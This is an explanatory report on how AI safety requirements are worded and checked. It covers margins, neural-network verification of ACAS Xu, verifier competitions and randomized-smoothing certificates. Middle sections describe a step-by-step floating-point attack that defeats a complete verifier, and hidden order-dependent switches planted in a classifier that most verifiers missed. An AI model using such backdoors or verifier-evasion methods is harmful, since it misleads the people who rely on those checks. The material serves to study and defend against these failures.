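# Thresholds, Bounds and Margins in AI Safety Requirements, and What Each Guarantees

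## Three ways to write a safety requirement

A safety requirement states what a system must not do, or how rarely it may do it, precisely enough that someone can check whether the system complies. The practice comes from aircraft, nuclear plants and factory machinery. Engineers and regulators now apply it to systems built on machine learning, such as networks that steer aircraft away from each other, robots that learn by trial and error, and language models that answer questions from the public. Most of these requirements contain a number, which can set a limit that no single case may cross, cap an average or a probability so that some cases may go over, or set how far the system must stay from a limit.

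The wording of a safety requirement matters at least as much as checking the system against it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, report that no accident of a modern aircraft came from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements. The faults were in the requirements themselves. For example, in the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, the engineers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor.

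### One robot, three requirements

Take a warehouse robot that must stay 1 metre from people. Its owner could write:

*The robot is at least 1.0 m from every person at every moment.*

A **threshold** is a limit that a quantity must respect in every case or at every moment. If a robot must keep a distance of at least 1.00 m, a pass at 0.99 m violates the requirement, even if it lasts only a tenth of a second and follows a year without violations. A pass at exactly 1.00 m meets the requirement but leaves no spare distance.

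The owner might decide that no machine can deliver this among people who walk up to it, and write instead:

*In any one shift, the chance that the robot comes closer than 1.0 m to someone is at most 1%.*

This is a **bound**, a limit on an average, a total or a probability over many steps or cases. Single cases may exceed it. If a robot has the full 1% chance of a breach in each shift, and shifts are independent, it has a 63% chance of at least one breach in a hundred shifts and still complies. The bound also treats a pass at 0.95 m the same as a collision, since each makes one bad shift. One percent per shift is a far weaker requirement than one percent per year. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a limit on the probability of leaving the safe region during a run is not equivalent to a limit on accumulated cost.

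Mathematicians also use "bound" for a value that a calculation shows a quantity cannot exceed. From here on that is always a *proved bound*.

The last version concerns what the robot measures:

*By the robot's own reading, every person is at least 1.2 m away.*

The extra 0.2 m is a **margin**, the distance between a quantity and its limit. People can measure a margin (a reading of 1.35 m shows 0.35 m to spare) or require one, as here. As a rule about readings, this requirement is also a threshold. It is meant to protect the real distance, which the robot can only estimate from its readings.

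### Why a margin works, and how large it must be

Some notation makes the argument short. Let x stand for the situation the system is in, and write the requirement as g(x) ≤ 0. For the robot, g(x) is 1.0 m minus the true distance to the nearest person, so g is negative when the robot is far enough away and positive when it is too close. Nobody can evaluate g directly. What a verifier can compute, or a sensor can measure, is an approximation ĝ, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε:

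|ĝ(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε

**Tightening** means enforcing a stricter limit than the real one, so that errors do not cause a real violation. Here that means enforcing ĝ ≤ −m for some margin m.

- If ĝ ≤ −m and m ≥ ε, then g ≤ ĝ + ε ≤ −m + ε ≤ 0, so the real requirement holds.
- If only ĝ ≤ 0, then g ≤ ĝ + ε ≤ ε, and nothing stronger follows.

If the sensor error is up to 0.15 m, a reading of 1.0 m allows a true distance as low as 0.85 m, while a reading of 1.2 m guarantees at least 1.05 m. The owner could have required a reading of 1.15 m and still guaranteed 1.0 m, so 0.05 m of the margin is spare.

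A **tolerance** is the largest violation that a check ignores, and it works like tightening with the sign reversed. Suppose someone sets the warehouse alarm to ignore readings down to 0.95 m because staff are tired of false alarms. The 0.05 m tolerance adds to the sensor error, so the robot can be 0.80 m from a person without triggering the alarm.

Tightening means the robot will sometimes stop unnecessarily. At a reading of 1.19 m it must halt, although the person may be 1.34 m away.

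*Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) proves a version of this argument for any set of possible errors, not only for an error given as a single number. The method adds each error in the set to the estimated state and keeps the worst safety value among the resulting states. The true state is one of these candidates, so its safety value cannot be worse than the one kept. For an obstacle, this amounts to treating the obstacle as larger than it is.

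*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) reports an experiment with and without this extra room on a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled platform, which estimated its position from a camera. When the controller treated the estimate as exact, the platform's true path left the safe region after 6.7 seconds. Both the true and measured paths stayed inside when the controller allowed for measurement error.

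Choosing ε is hard because it has to cover every source of error between the checked value and the true one, and it is easy to leave one out. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025), which deals with mobile robots, separates two of these errors: the gap between the planned and estimated states, and the gap between the estimated and true states. Tightening the constraint for only the first gap would keep the robot's estimated position clear of a shelf, but the robot itself could still hit it.

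Delay is another source. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the alarm level by subtracting from the limit both the measurement error and the furthest the quantity can move while the system samples, detects and responds. For a quantity that falls toward danger, as distance does, these are added instead. In one of the paper's examples, a person walks at 1.6 m/s toward a robot moving at 1.0 m/s, so each 100 milliseconds of delay closes the gap by 0.26 m. At those speeds, the warehouse robot's spare 0.05 m lasts about 19 milliseconds. To absorb a full 100 milliseconds, the alarm would have to sound at 1.41 m, and if people in the aisles normally pass at 1.3 m, ordinary passes would set it off. The paper treats such a conflict as a design fault, to be fixed by a faster response, a slower robot or a narrower area of operation rather than by adjusting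 the alarm level until the alarms stop.

Industrial safety standards already compute the required distance this way instead of fixing it at a round number. ISO (2025), the international standards body, puts the calculation for robot cells in a binding annex of its standard ISO 10218-2. The formulas previously sat in a separate technical specification, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out the version from that specification:

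S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are movement: how far the person can walk while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot travels while reacting, and how far it travels while braking. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensing field before the sensor picks it up. Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the person's position and the robot's, which is to say they are margins for ε. (The standard leaves out the hazards of a robot's mobility on a moving platform, so the warehouse robot borrows the reasoning and not the rule.)

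Yang and colleagues calculate how the required separation changes when conditions drift. With good brakes and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, their formula requires 1.90 m. With weaker brakes, an additional 60 milliseconds of reaction time and an additional 0.10 m of sensing uncertainty, it requires 2.86 m. A measured separation of 2.0 m meets the old requirement but falls 0.86 m short of the new one. Of the 0.96 m increase, 0.70 m comes from the weaker brakes, so a better sensor would have helped little.

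### Checking before use and during operation

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways to establish that a system meets its safety requirements. In static verification, someone analyses the design or the program before the system is used and draws a conclusion about every case the analysis covers. The active way uses a **runtime monitor**, a program that watches the system in operation and raises an alarm or intervenes when the system breaks a requirement or is about to.

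A verifier is **sound** if it never declares a false property true, and **complete** if, given enough time, it declares every true property true. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) applies these definitions to verifiers that may answer true, false or unknown. Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone, because a verifier can be sound by always answering "unknown" or complete by always answering "true".

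The robot's distance check has the same trade-off. If readings can be off by up to 0.15 m, a check that passes only readings of at least 1.15 m is sound, because everything it passes is really at least 1.0 m away, but it rejects some safe distances. Lowering the cutoff to 0.85 m makes the check complete, because every safe distance now passes, but so do some people who are only 0.70 m away. The obvious cutoff, 1.0 m, makes the check neither sound nor complete. No cutoff achieves both while the error stays at 0.15 m. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as ruling out missed violations, though it may leave false alarms, and completeness as ruling out false alarms. For safety, soundness usually comes first, but a check that rejects too many safe distances can make the robot useless.

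The form of the requirement affects what each kind of check can show. For the threshold, verification before use can in principle cover every moment of every shift, given assumptions about how fast people walk, how well the brakes work and what the sensor can detect. The conclusion holds for the analysed model, which may differ from the machine on the floor (for neural networks, even the computer's rounding can make a difference). A monitor checks the actual machine, but only at intervals. As Yang and colleagues note, finding the clearance non-negative at each check does not show that it never fell below zero in between.

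A single shift gives almost no evidence about whether a system meets the bound, because the bound allows some breaches and a clean shift is expected anyway. If the true chance of a breach is p, then n independent shifts pass without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 300 clean shifts support a limit of about 1%, with 95% confidence. Collecting them takes most of a year at one shift a day, and the 1% limit assumes that the shifts are independent. Yang and colleagues take 300 runs in 15 sessions of 20, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each session, and find that they carry as much information as about 103 independent runs. The rule of three then supports a limit of about 2.9% instead of 1%.

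A requirement can also be tightened statistically. In the same paper's hypothetical release test for warehouse-picking robots, the limit on unsafe actions is 1%, and the upper end of the confidence range, not the observed rate, must stay below it. A model with 2 unsafe actions in 1,000 trials passes that part of the test because its upper end is 0.60%. A model with 12 fails. A model with 8 would also fail, even though its observed rate is 0.8%, because the same formula puts its upper end at about 1.4%.

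### What "nearly satisfied" can mean

People say that a system nearly meets a requirement, or meets it approximately, and they may have any of three situations in mind.

The robot may miss the threshold *by a small amount*, coming within 0.97 m of someone but never closer. It then still meets a slightly weaker threshold, g ≤ 0.03. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens just past the limit. Three centimetres rarely matter when the robot is about a metre from a person, but they do at the edge of a loading dock.

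Some safety requirements only require a system to comply *in most cases*, such as by keeping its distance in 99 shifts out of 100. Such a requirement doesn't limit what the system does in the remaining shift, which could include a collision.

The robot may also comply as far as an imperfect check can tell. If every reading was at least 1.0 m and the readings are accurate to within 0.15 m, the true distance was always at least 0.85 m, and the robot may never have broken the requirement. If nobody knows how accurate the readings are, we can't conclude anything from them about the true distance.

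Tightening the check completely removes doubt about measurement, provided the error limit is right. It does not by itself fix the failures of a robot that complies only in most cases, because those are real breaches. The senses can also combine. If the sensor is accurate to within 0.15 m only 99% of the time, a tightened check gives a bound on the true distance rather than a threshold, and in the remaining 1% the distance could be anything.

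*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) calls the first two situations "soft" and "probabilistic" constraints. A soft constraint may be exceeded by some amount ε, at a penalty, and a probabilistic constraint holds with at least a stated probability. The paper has no separate level for uncertainty about where the robot is, because its formulation sets aside the problem of estimating the state.

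### Fixed terms and four questions

Sources use these terms differently. Brunke and colleagues call a limit on an expected total a "threshold", which this report calls a bound, and their ε is a permitted violation, not a measurement error. The meaning of "sound" also varies between papers on the same subject. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound verifier to produce only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, while *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) treats the requirement on counterexamples as part of completeness. This report keeps the meanings given above, whatever word a source uses. A **guarantee** is a statement of what will hold, for which cases, with what probability and under which assumptions.

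Four questions apply to each of the nine cases that follow:

1. What does the requirement limit?
2. Over which cases does the promise hold?
3. How does anyone check it?
4. What does an error of size ε cost?

Under the threshold, a sensor error of 0.15 m lets the robot come at most 0.15 m closer to a person than allowed. Under the bound, the same error can leave an unknown number of bad shifts uncounted. If the robot logs a breach only when its reading drops below 1.0 m, passes between 0.85 m and 1.0 m can go unlogged, and the true rate may exceed the logged one by a little or a lot. The size of the gap depends on how often people walk by at that range, which no sensor's data sheet lists.

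## Proving a hard limit on a neural network's output

For a small enough neural network, a computer can prove that an output never crosses a threshold, whatever the input. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It receives the distance, direction, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft (the intruder) and picks one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means carry on, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

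ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, and engineers worried about fitting this into certified aircraft hardware. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out wrong advisories from the networks, because the inputs vary continuously and an error can lie between any two tested points.

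Each network gives every advisory a score, and the lowest score wins. The first property that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder that is far away and slow. As an inequality over a box of inputs, it reads:

score("clear of conflict") ≤ 1500 for every input with

- distance to the intruder from 55,947.691 to 60,760 feet
- direction and heading of the intruder anywhere from −π to π
- own speed from 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second
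- intruder's speed from 0 to 60 feet per second

The intruder is at least 17 km away and moves no faster than a car in town, while the aircraft flies at more than 1,250 km/h. The formal statement gives only these three limits. The other limits here come from another property in the same paper, which covers all distances and angles.

The property limits only the "clear of conflict" score, so a network can keep that score below 1500 and still score every other advisory lower. Katz and colleagues tested for this with a second property over the same box, which requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score of the five. Of the 36 networks they checked, 35 broke it. They proved the 1500 limit for 41 of the 45 networks, so at least 31 networks meet the limit but rate "clear of conflict" worst somewhere in the box. The 1500 limit therefore does not guarantee that the system never orders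 needless turns. The researchers later judged this behavior acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous advisory.

### How a verifier proves the limit

The neurons in these networks are simple. Each one adds up its inputs with certain weights and passes on the total if it is positive, or 0 if it is negative. This function, max(0, z), is called a ReLU. A toy network with two of them is enough to show how the proofs work. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

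h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
f = h₁ + h₂

*Interval propagation* uses the range of the inputs to bound each later value in the network. Both sums, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, lie between −2 and 2. The ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and f lies between 0 and 4. This proves that f never exceeds 4, so if the requirement is f ≤ 5, the verifier can stop here. The proof covers infinitely many inputs and takes only a few additions.

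Now suppose the requirement is f ≤ 3. The network meets it, since f never exceeds 2, but the verifier returns "unknown" because its proved bound of 4 is above the limit and it has found no violation. The bound is loose because interval propagation ignores that both neurons receive the same x₂. Since h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ only when x₂ = −1, they cannot both reach 2 at once.

Let M be the true maximum of the network's output, L the limit and s the slack in the proved bound, so that the verifier computes M + s. The verifier can prove the requirement only if M + s ≤ L, which means that the true margin L − M must be at least s. If a safe network has a smaller margin, an incomplete verifier returns "unknown".

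The verifier can reduce the slack by cutting the box into slices and bounding each one separately. With the range of x₂ cut into k equal slices, the proved bound in each slice is 2 + 2/k. Proving a limit of 3 therefore takes two slices, a limit of 2.5 takes four, and a limit of 2.01 takes 200. No number of slices proves a limit of exactly 2. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so halving a box in all five directions makes 32 smaller boxes.

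A complete verifier for ReLU networks splits on the neurons instead. Each ReLU is either active (its sum is positive and passes through) or inactive (it outputs 0), and within any combination of these states the network is an ordinary linear function:

| h₁ | h₂ | f | largest f |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| inactive | active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
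| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

In the top row x₂ cancels out, and the interval bounds did not account for this. The maximum over all four cases is 2, so the case-by-case method proves f ≤ 2, even though that limit leaves no margin.

Each neuron can split the problem into two cases, so the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network could make 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely. Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of the splitting in practice. It looks for an input that breaks the property, using an extension of the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It lets neurons hold inconsistent values during the search and repairs them one at a time, splitting a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the interval for each neuron's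 sum, and a neuron whose sum can only be positive, or only negative, needs no split. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

The 41 proofs of the 1500 limit took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits. Attempts on the other four networks timed out. Reluplex also found an input for which one network gave the wrong advisory. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either repeat that advisory or give "clear of conflict", but it did neither. There were already signs of this discrepancy in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

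A yes-or-no verifier can also measure a margin if someone runs it repeatedly with different limits. Katz and colleagues did this for small changes to the input. At one test point, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in any input alters the advisory and found a change of at most 0.05 that does, so the margin at that point lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

These proofs concern what the network outputs for a given set of readings. They do not show that following its advice keeps aircraft from colliding, and Katz and colleagues leave that proof to future work.

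### What rounding does at the limit

The proofs so far treat the network as a function on real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so both the running network and most verifiers round after nearly every operation. Reluplex measures its accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

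Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to produce counterexamples to the claims of MIPVerify, a complete verifier for image classifiers. MIPVerify checks robustness, which requires the network to give the same label to every image whose pixels differ from a given image by at most a fixed amount. Expressed as a threshold, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label must stay above 0.

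Their attack has three steps.

1. Take an image that the verifier accepts as robust and dim it. Search for the brightness at which the verifier only just accepts the image, so that dimming it by another ten-millionth makes the verifier reject it.
2. Use the verifier to find the worst permitted variation of this dimmed image, where the correct label wins by almost nothing.
3. Change small patches of pixels at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, staying within the permitted variation, and keep each change that lowers the winning score. Stop when the network, as it actually runs, gives the wrong label.

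The attack produces an image that the verifier had ruled out. Jia and Rinard tried it on 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs, each with five implementations of the network's arithmetic, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The photographs were easier to attack, with 66 successes out of 160 against 16 out of 160 for the digits. The attack worked in half the cases on the most vulnerable implementation, which used a fast convolution method with larger rounding errors. Many attempts failed because the verifier ran out of time before locating the limit precisely enough.

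The same dimmed images show the effect of an incomplete verifier's slack. CROWN, which propagates linear bounds instead of plain intervals, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits and for none of the dimmed versions. MIPVerify accepted all 64 images. No one found a counterexample for most of the dimmed images, so CROWN's slack was wasteful here, but it also kept CROWN from certifying images whose margin was smaller than the rounding error.

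That protection disappears if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN verified as robust but that failed on all five implementations. The deciding scores differed by only about 10⁻⁷, but a final layer could multiply them by 10⁷, making them look like ordinary scores between −2 and 2.

Szász and colleagues went further and asked whether a verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly would be enough. It would not. The reason is that the order of additions matters in floating-point arithmetic. In double precision there is no number between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Computed from left to right,

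2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0
2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

The order in which a neuron adds up its inputs depends on the hardware, the software library and even on how many network inputs the machine processes together.

A verifier that is sound for a network computed in exact arithmetic is not necessarily sound for the deployed network, which rounds its results and may add numbers in a different order. Szász and colleagues give an example that adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³, and then subtracts 2⁵³. The exact answer is 512, and a verifier that propagates intervals in the written order returns an interval containing only 512. But a machine that starts with 2⁵³ loses each 1 to rounding and ends with 0, which is outside that interval. They prove that this can happen with interval methods under any fixed rounding rule, as long as the machine may add in any order.

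They then planted such sums in a digit classifier as hidden switches. The network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly with the switch off and 0.11% with it on. One switch was on when a graphics processor handled images one at a time and off when the same software handled them in batches of ten.

Ten verifier set-ups examined these networks on 100 images. All ten missed both the switch that reacts to numerical precision and the 512-ones switch. Six missed an order-based switch of medium difficulty, and all ten caught the easiest one. However, the 512-ones switch did not turn on in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, because few orders of addition trigger it. They argue that a sound verifier should still find it, since listing the orders that a complex machine might use is very hard.

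### Which repairs work

The obvious fix is to add a margin m, requiring f ≥ m instead of f ≥ 0, or, for the ACAS Xu property, a score of at most 1500 − m. By the same argument as for the warehouse robot, this works if m is at least ε, where ε is now the largest possible difference between the verifier's result and the deployed network's.

For rounding error in ordinary networks, ε seems to be small. Jia and Rinard's random search always succeeded when the correct label was ahead by less than 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and the largest lead it ever overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. A required margin of 0.001 would probably have stopped their attack on these networks. However, these results come from one search method and don't prove a bound on ε. Jia and Rinard reject such fixes because someone who verifies a network for pixel changes of 0.1 and claims only 0.09999 doesn't know whether that difference is large enough.

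A margin chosen by habit fails against a network built to deceive, because the attacker can multiply a difference of 10⁻⁷ until it exceeds any fixed m. A margin calculated from the network's own weights works better. It can use the textbook result that adding n numbers in double precision, in any order, gives an error of at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of their absolute values. For the 512-ones switch this bound is about 1,026, so an error estimate based on it would have included the value 0 and exposed the switch. But the formula assumes the worst case at every neuron. In a large network these allowances accumulate from layer to layer, and the verifier may return "unknown" for harmless networks.

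How much a rounding error matters also depends on the property. A "clear of conflict" score of 1500.001 is no more dangerous than one of 1500. But another ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and approaching. At the speeds it covers, the aircraft close that distance in less than a second. If two scores are nearly tied there, an error in the last digit can determine whether the system advises a turn.

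Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of some small unit, removes the dependence on order. Adding whole multiples is exact unless the total overflows, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1 in any order. Jia and Rinard describe a variant that still runs on ordinary floating-point hardware. It uses units chosen so that every correct result is a multiple of some step larger than 2E, where E is a generous upper limit on the implementation's error. The computed value is then within E of the correct multiple and closer to it than to any other, so rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error completely. This prevents both ordinary rounding error and order-based switches, provided that the verifier analyses the same rounded network that people deploy. However, researchers know much less about training and verifying such networks.

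The remaining option is to model the deployment. If the machine always adds in the same order, with known precision and rounding, a verifier can follow the same steps. Szász and colleagues prove that interval propagation is sound for the deployed network under these conditions. This also stops deliberate switches, but only on that machine. A new library version or a different batch size can change the order and void the guarantee. If the order varies at random, the verifier needs the order that gives the most extreme result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. The approach looks more promising for a fixed program on certified aircraft hardware than for a network on a shared graphics processor.

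Using exact arithmetic only in the verifier solves neither problem, because it proves the limit for an ideal network without rounding errors, not for the deployed network.

### Building the tolerance into the question

A different approach is to stop demanding an exact answer at the limit. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) develops this idea for questions harder than those about ReLU networks. Given enough time, an algorithm can decide any linear property of a ReLU network with rational weights, because there are finitely many linear cases to check. But no algorithm can decide every question about real numbers once formulas can contain functions such as sine, which appear in models of a turning aircraft.

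Much of the difficulty arises when the true maximum equals the limit. Suppose a computer can calculate the maximum M of a function over a box of inputs to any desired precision, but never exactly. If M differs from the limit L, a precise enough calculation will eventually show which is larger. But if M equals L, every calculation leaves open the possibility that M is slightly larger, so the computer never finishes.

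A δ-complete procedure answers either "safe" or "unsafe if the limits are moved by δ". In an example with L = 1500 and δ = 1, the procedure calculates M with an error of at most 0.25.

- If the result is 1499.5 or less, M is at most 1499.75, and the procedure answers "safe".
- If the result is above 1499.5, M is above 1499.25, so some input would break a limit of 1499. The procedure answers "unsafe if the limit moves by 1".

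The procedure always finishes, because it compares a calculated number with 1499.5 and never has to establish that two real numbers are equal. When M lies between 1499 and 1500, both answers are true and the procedure may give either. Allowing either answer makes the question decidable, as long as the inputs have bounded ranges and a computer can approximate the functions involved.

"Safe" is the stronger answer because it applies to the real limit, with no tolerance. "Unsafe if the limits are moved by δ" may be a false alarm, but only for a system whose margin is smaller than δ, so an engineer who would have required a margin of δ anyway loses nothing. The method suits learned barrier functions, for example, which certify that a moving system stays inside a safe region. A "safe" answer about the ideal function does not guarantee that a deployed machine is safe if it adds in a different order.

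### What current verifiers can do

Since 2020, developers of these programs have competed annually in VNN-COMP, which still includes ACAS Xu as a benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 186 ACAS Xu tasks, which combine the 45 networks with ten properties and have a time limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, Reluplex needed more than two and a half hours on average for each proof of the 1500 limit. All seven tools in the 2025 ranking entered the ACAS Xu benchmark. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 others across the main track's 16 benchmarks. It combines linear bounds with splitting into cases and runs on graphics processors.

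A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A tool therefore gains on average from guessing whenever it is more than 93.75% sure, so the rules discourage unsound methods without forbidding them. One entrant, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs and answers "holds" if the sampled range looks safe, a method its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound.

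The organisers can check a claimed violation by running the network on the counterexample. In 2025 some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another, so the organisers scored the competition twice. With no tolerance, they counted 62 incorrect results in the main track (55 from SobolBox, 5 from NeuralSAT and 2 from CORA). With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the violation, the count rose to 495. The number of accepted violations per tool stayed the same. All 433 additional errors were "holds" answers that became wrong because the looser check accepted a counterexample from another tool. SobolBox had 382 of these errors, and NNV, CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT had between 2 and 19 each. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results under either rule.

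Not all of these additional errors show a fault in a verifier. A property can hold exactly while some input comes within 10⁻⁶ of breaking it. "Holds" is then the right answer to the original question, but the wrong answer to the relaxed one, which counts that input as a violation. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for changing the rules, since with a tolerance two tools could contradict each other and both be right. A δ-complete procedure allows the same overlap on purpose, but the competition had not asked the relaxed question.

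Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run that input through one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample counts, and any tool that answered "holds" takes the penalty. If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of breaking it, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points, but tools that answered "holds" keep theirs, so contradictory answers can both score. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the reference software also rounds, and a case very close to the limit may give a different result on another system.

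α,β-CROWN won again in 2026. Second place among 13 tools went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write over two months. The extended track also gained two new sets of ACAS Xu tasks, in a specification language that can relate several networks, or several runs of one network, to each other.

The answer "holds" remains much harder to check than a counterexample. If no tool finds a violation, one may still exist. The organisers therefore include tasks with known answers. The SoundnessBench benchmark hides counterexamples that standard search methods have trouble finding, so a tool that answers "holds" on such a task probably has a bug. Kaulen and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring every "holds" answer to include a proof that a separate program can check. Checking these proofs would catch errors in the verifier, but each proof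 would still apply only to the arithmetic it assumes.

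## A certified radius around an image

Exact verifiers can handle ACAS Xu because its networks have only 300 neurons each. Networks that classify photographs are far larger, and attackers can often make them mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, built a new classifier around such a network and showed how to certify it by counting votes. Their method gives each image a **certified radius**, a distance within which no change to the image can alter the label. This radius is a margin, because the nearest image with a different label is at least that far away.

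### From votes to a radius

Let the pixel values run from 0 to 1. The *smoothed classifier* returns the label that the network gives most often when random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. Nobody can calculate the probability of that label exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
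2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence limit p, chosen so that the label's true probability is at least p in 99.9% of such runs.
4. If p is above one half, output the label and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because a label that won the first vote may have won partly by luck. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

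To see why the formula holds, picture the noisy copies as a cloud of points centred on the image. The network gives the winning label to at least a share p of the cloud. An attacker who changes the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud by d, and some of it may enter a region where the network gives another label. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst such region has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. If that boundary has a share p of the cloud on the near side, it lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre. After the move, the share on the near side is

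Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

which stays above one half as long as d < σΦ⁻¹(p), that is, until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. Every other network with the same p does at least as well. The proof assumes nothing about the network, and no larger radius is possible for someone who knows only p.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 100,000 copies get the same label. By the rule of three, with 6.9/n in place of 3/n for 99.9% confidence, the chance of any other label is at most about 0.00007. That gives p ≈ 0.99993 and a radius of 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9. No image can get a larger radius with these settings, and using ten times as many copies would raise the maximum only to about 2.2.

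With less agreement, the radius shrinks:

| Lower limit p | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 or less | none |

At one half, another label may be equally likely, so the smallest change to the image could make that label win. The procedure then abstains, just as an incomplete verifier returns "unknown". The top label needs about 50,490 of the 100,000 votes to avoid an abstention.

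The procedure also abstains on some images that have a radius, because it assumes that one other label could have all the remaining probability. For example, if the top label has 45% and no other has more than 10%, a fuller formula in the same paper gives a radius of 0.29. That formula requires confidence limits for several labels at once, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tests ways of computing them.

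### Two guarantees in one certificate

If the label's true probability is at least p, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within the radius. The radius is a threshold with no exceptions, even against an attacker who knows the network completely. However, that condition on p holds only with 99.9% probability over the random noise drawn during certification.

The 0.1% is therefore the most likely a certificate is to be wrong, not the share of attacks that succeed. No change within the radius alters the smoothed classifier's label unless the certificate is wrong, in which case some change may alter it reliably. The risk applies to each image separately, so among 500 images with independent noise there is up to a 39% chance that at least one certificate is wrong.

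The same error in p changes the radius more when p is closer to 1, so the largest radii are the most sensitive to errors in the estimate. At σ = 0.5, overstating p by 0.01 adds about 0.03 to the radius if the true probability is 0.89, but about 0.40 if it is 0.989.

A certificate covers one image and the images within the certified radius around it. Researchers summarise many certificates as *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that get the correct label with at least a given radius. Certified accuracy gives no guarantee for a new photograph, which needs its own certificate, computed from 100,000 noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per photograph, and *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 photographs this way would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The certificate also doesn't show that the label is correct. For example, a photograph of a dog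 that is labelled as a cat can still have a large certified radius.

### What the deployed classifier adds

The certificate describes an ideal smoothed classifier that uses the true probabilities. The program people use has to rely on samples, as the certification procedure does. In Cohen and colleagues' version, it takes a vote over fewer noisy copies of the image than certification uses. It returns the top label only if the lead is large enough to keep the chance of returning a label other than the ideal classifier's below 0.1%. Otherwise it abstains.

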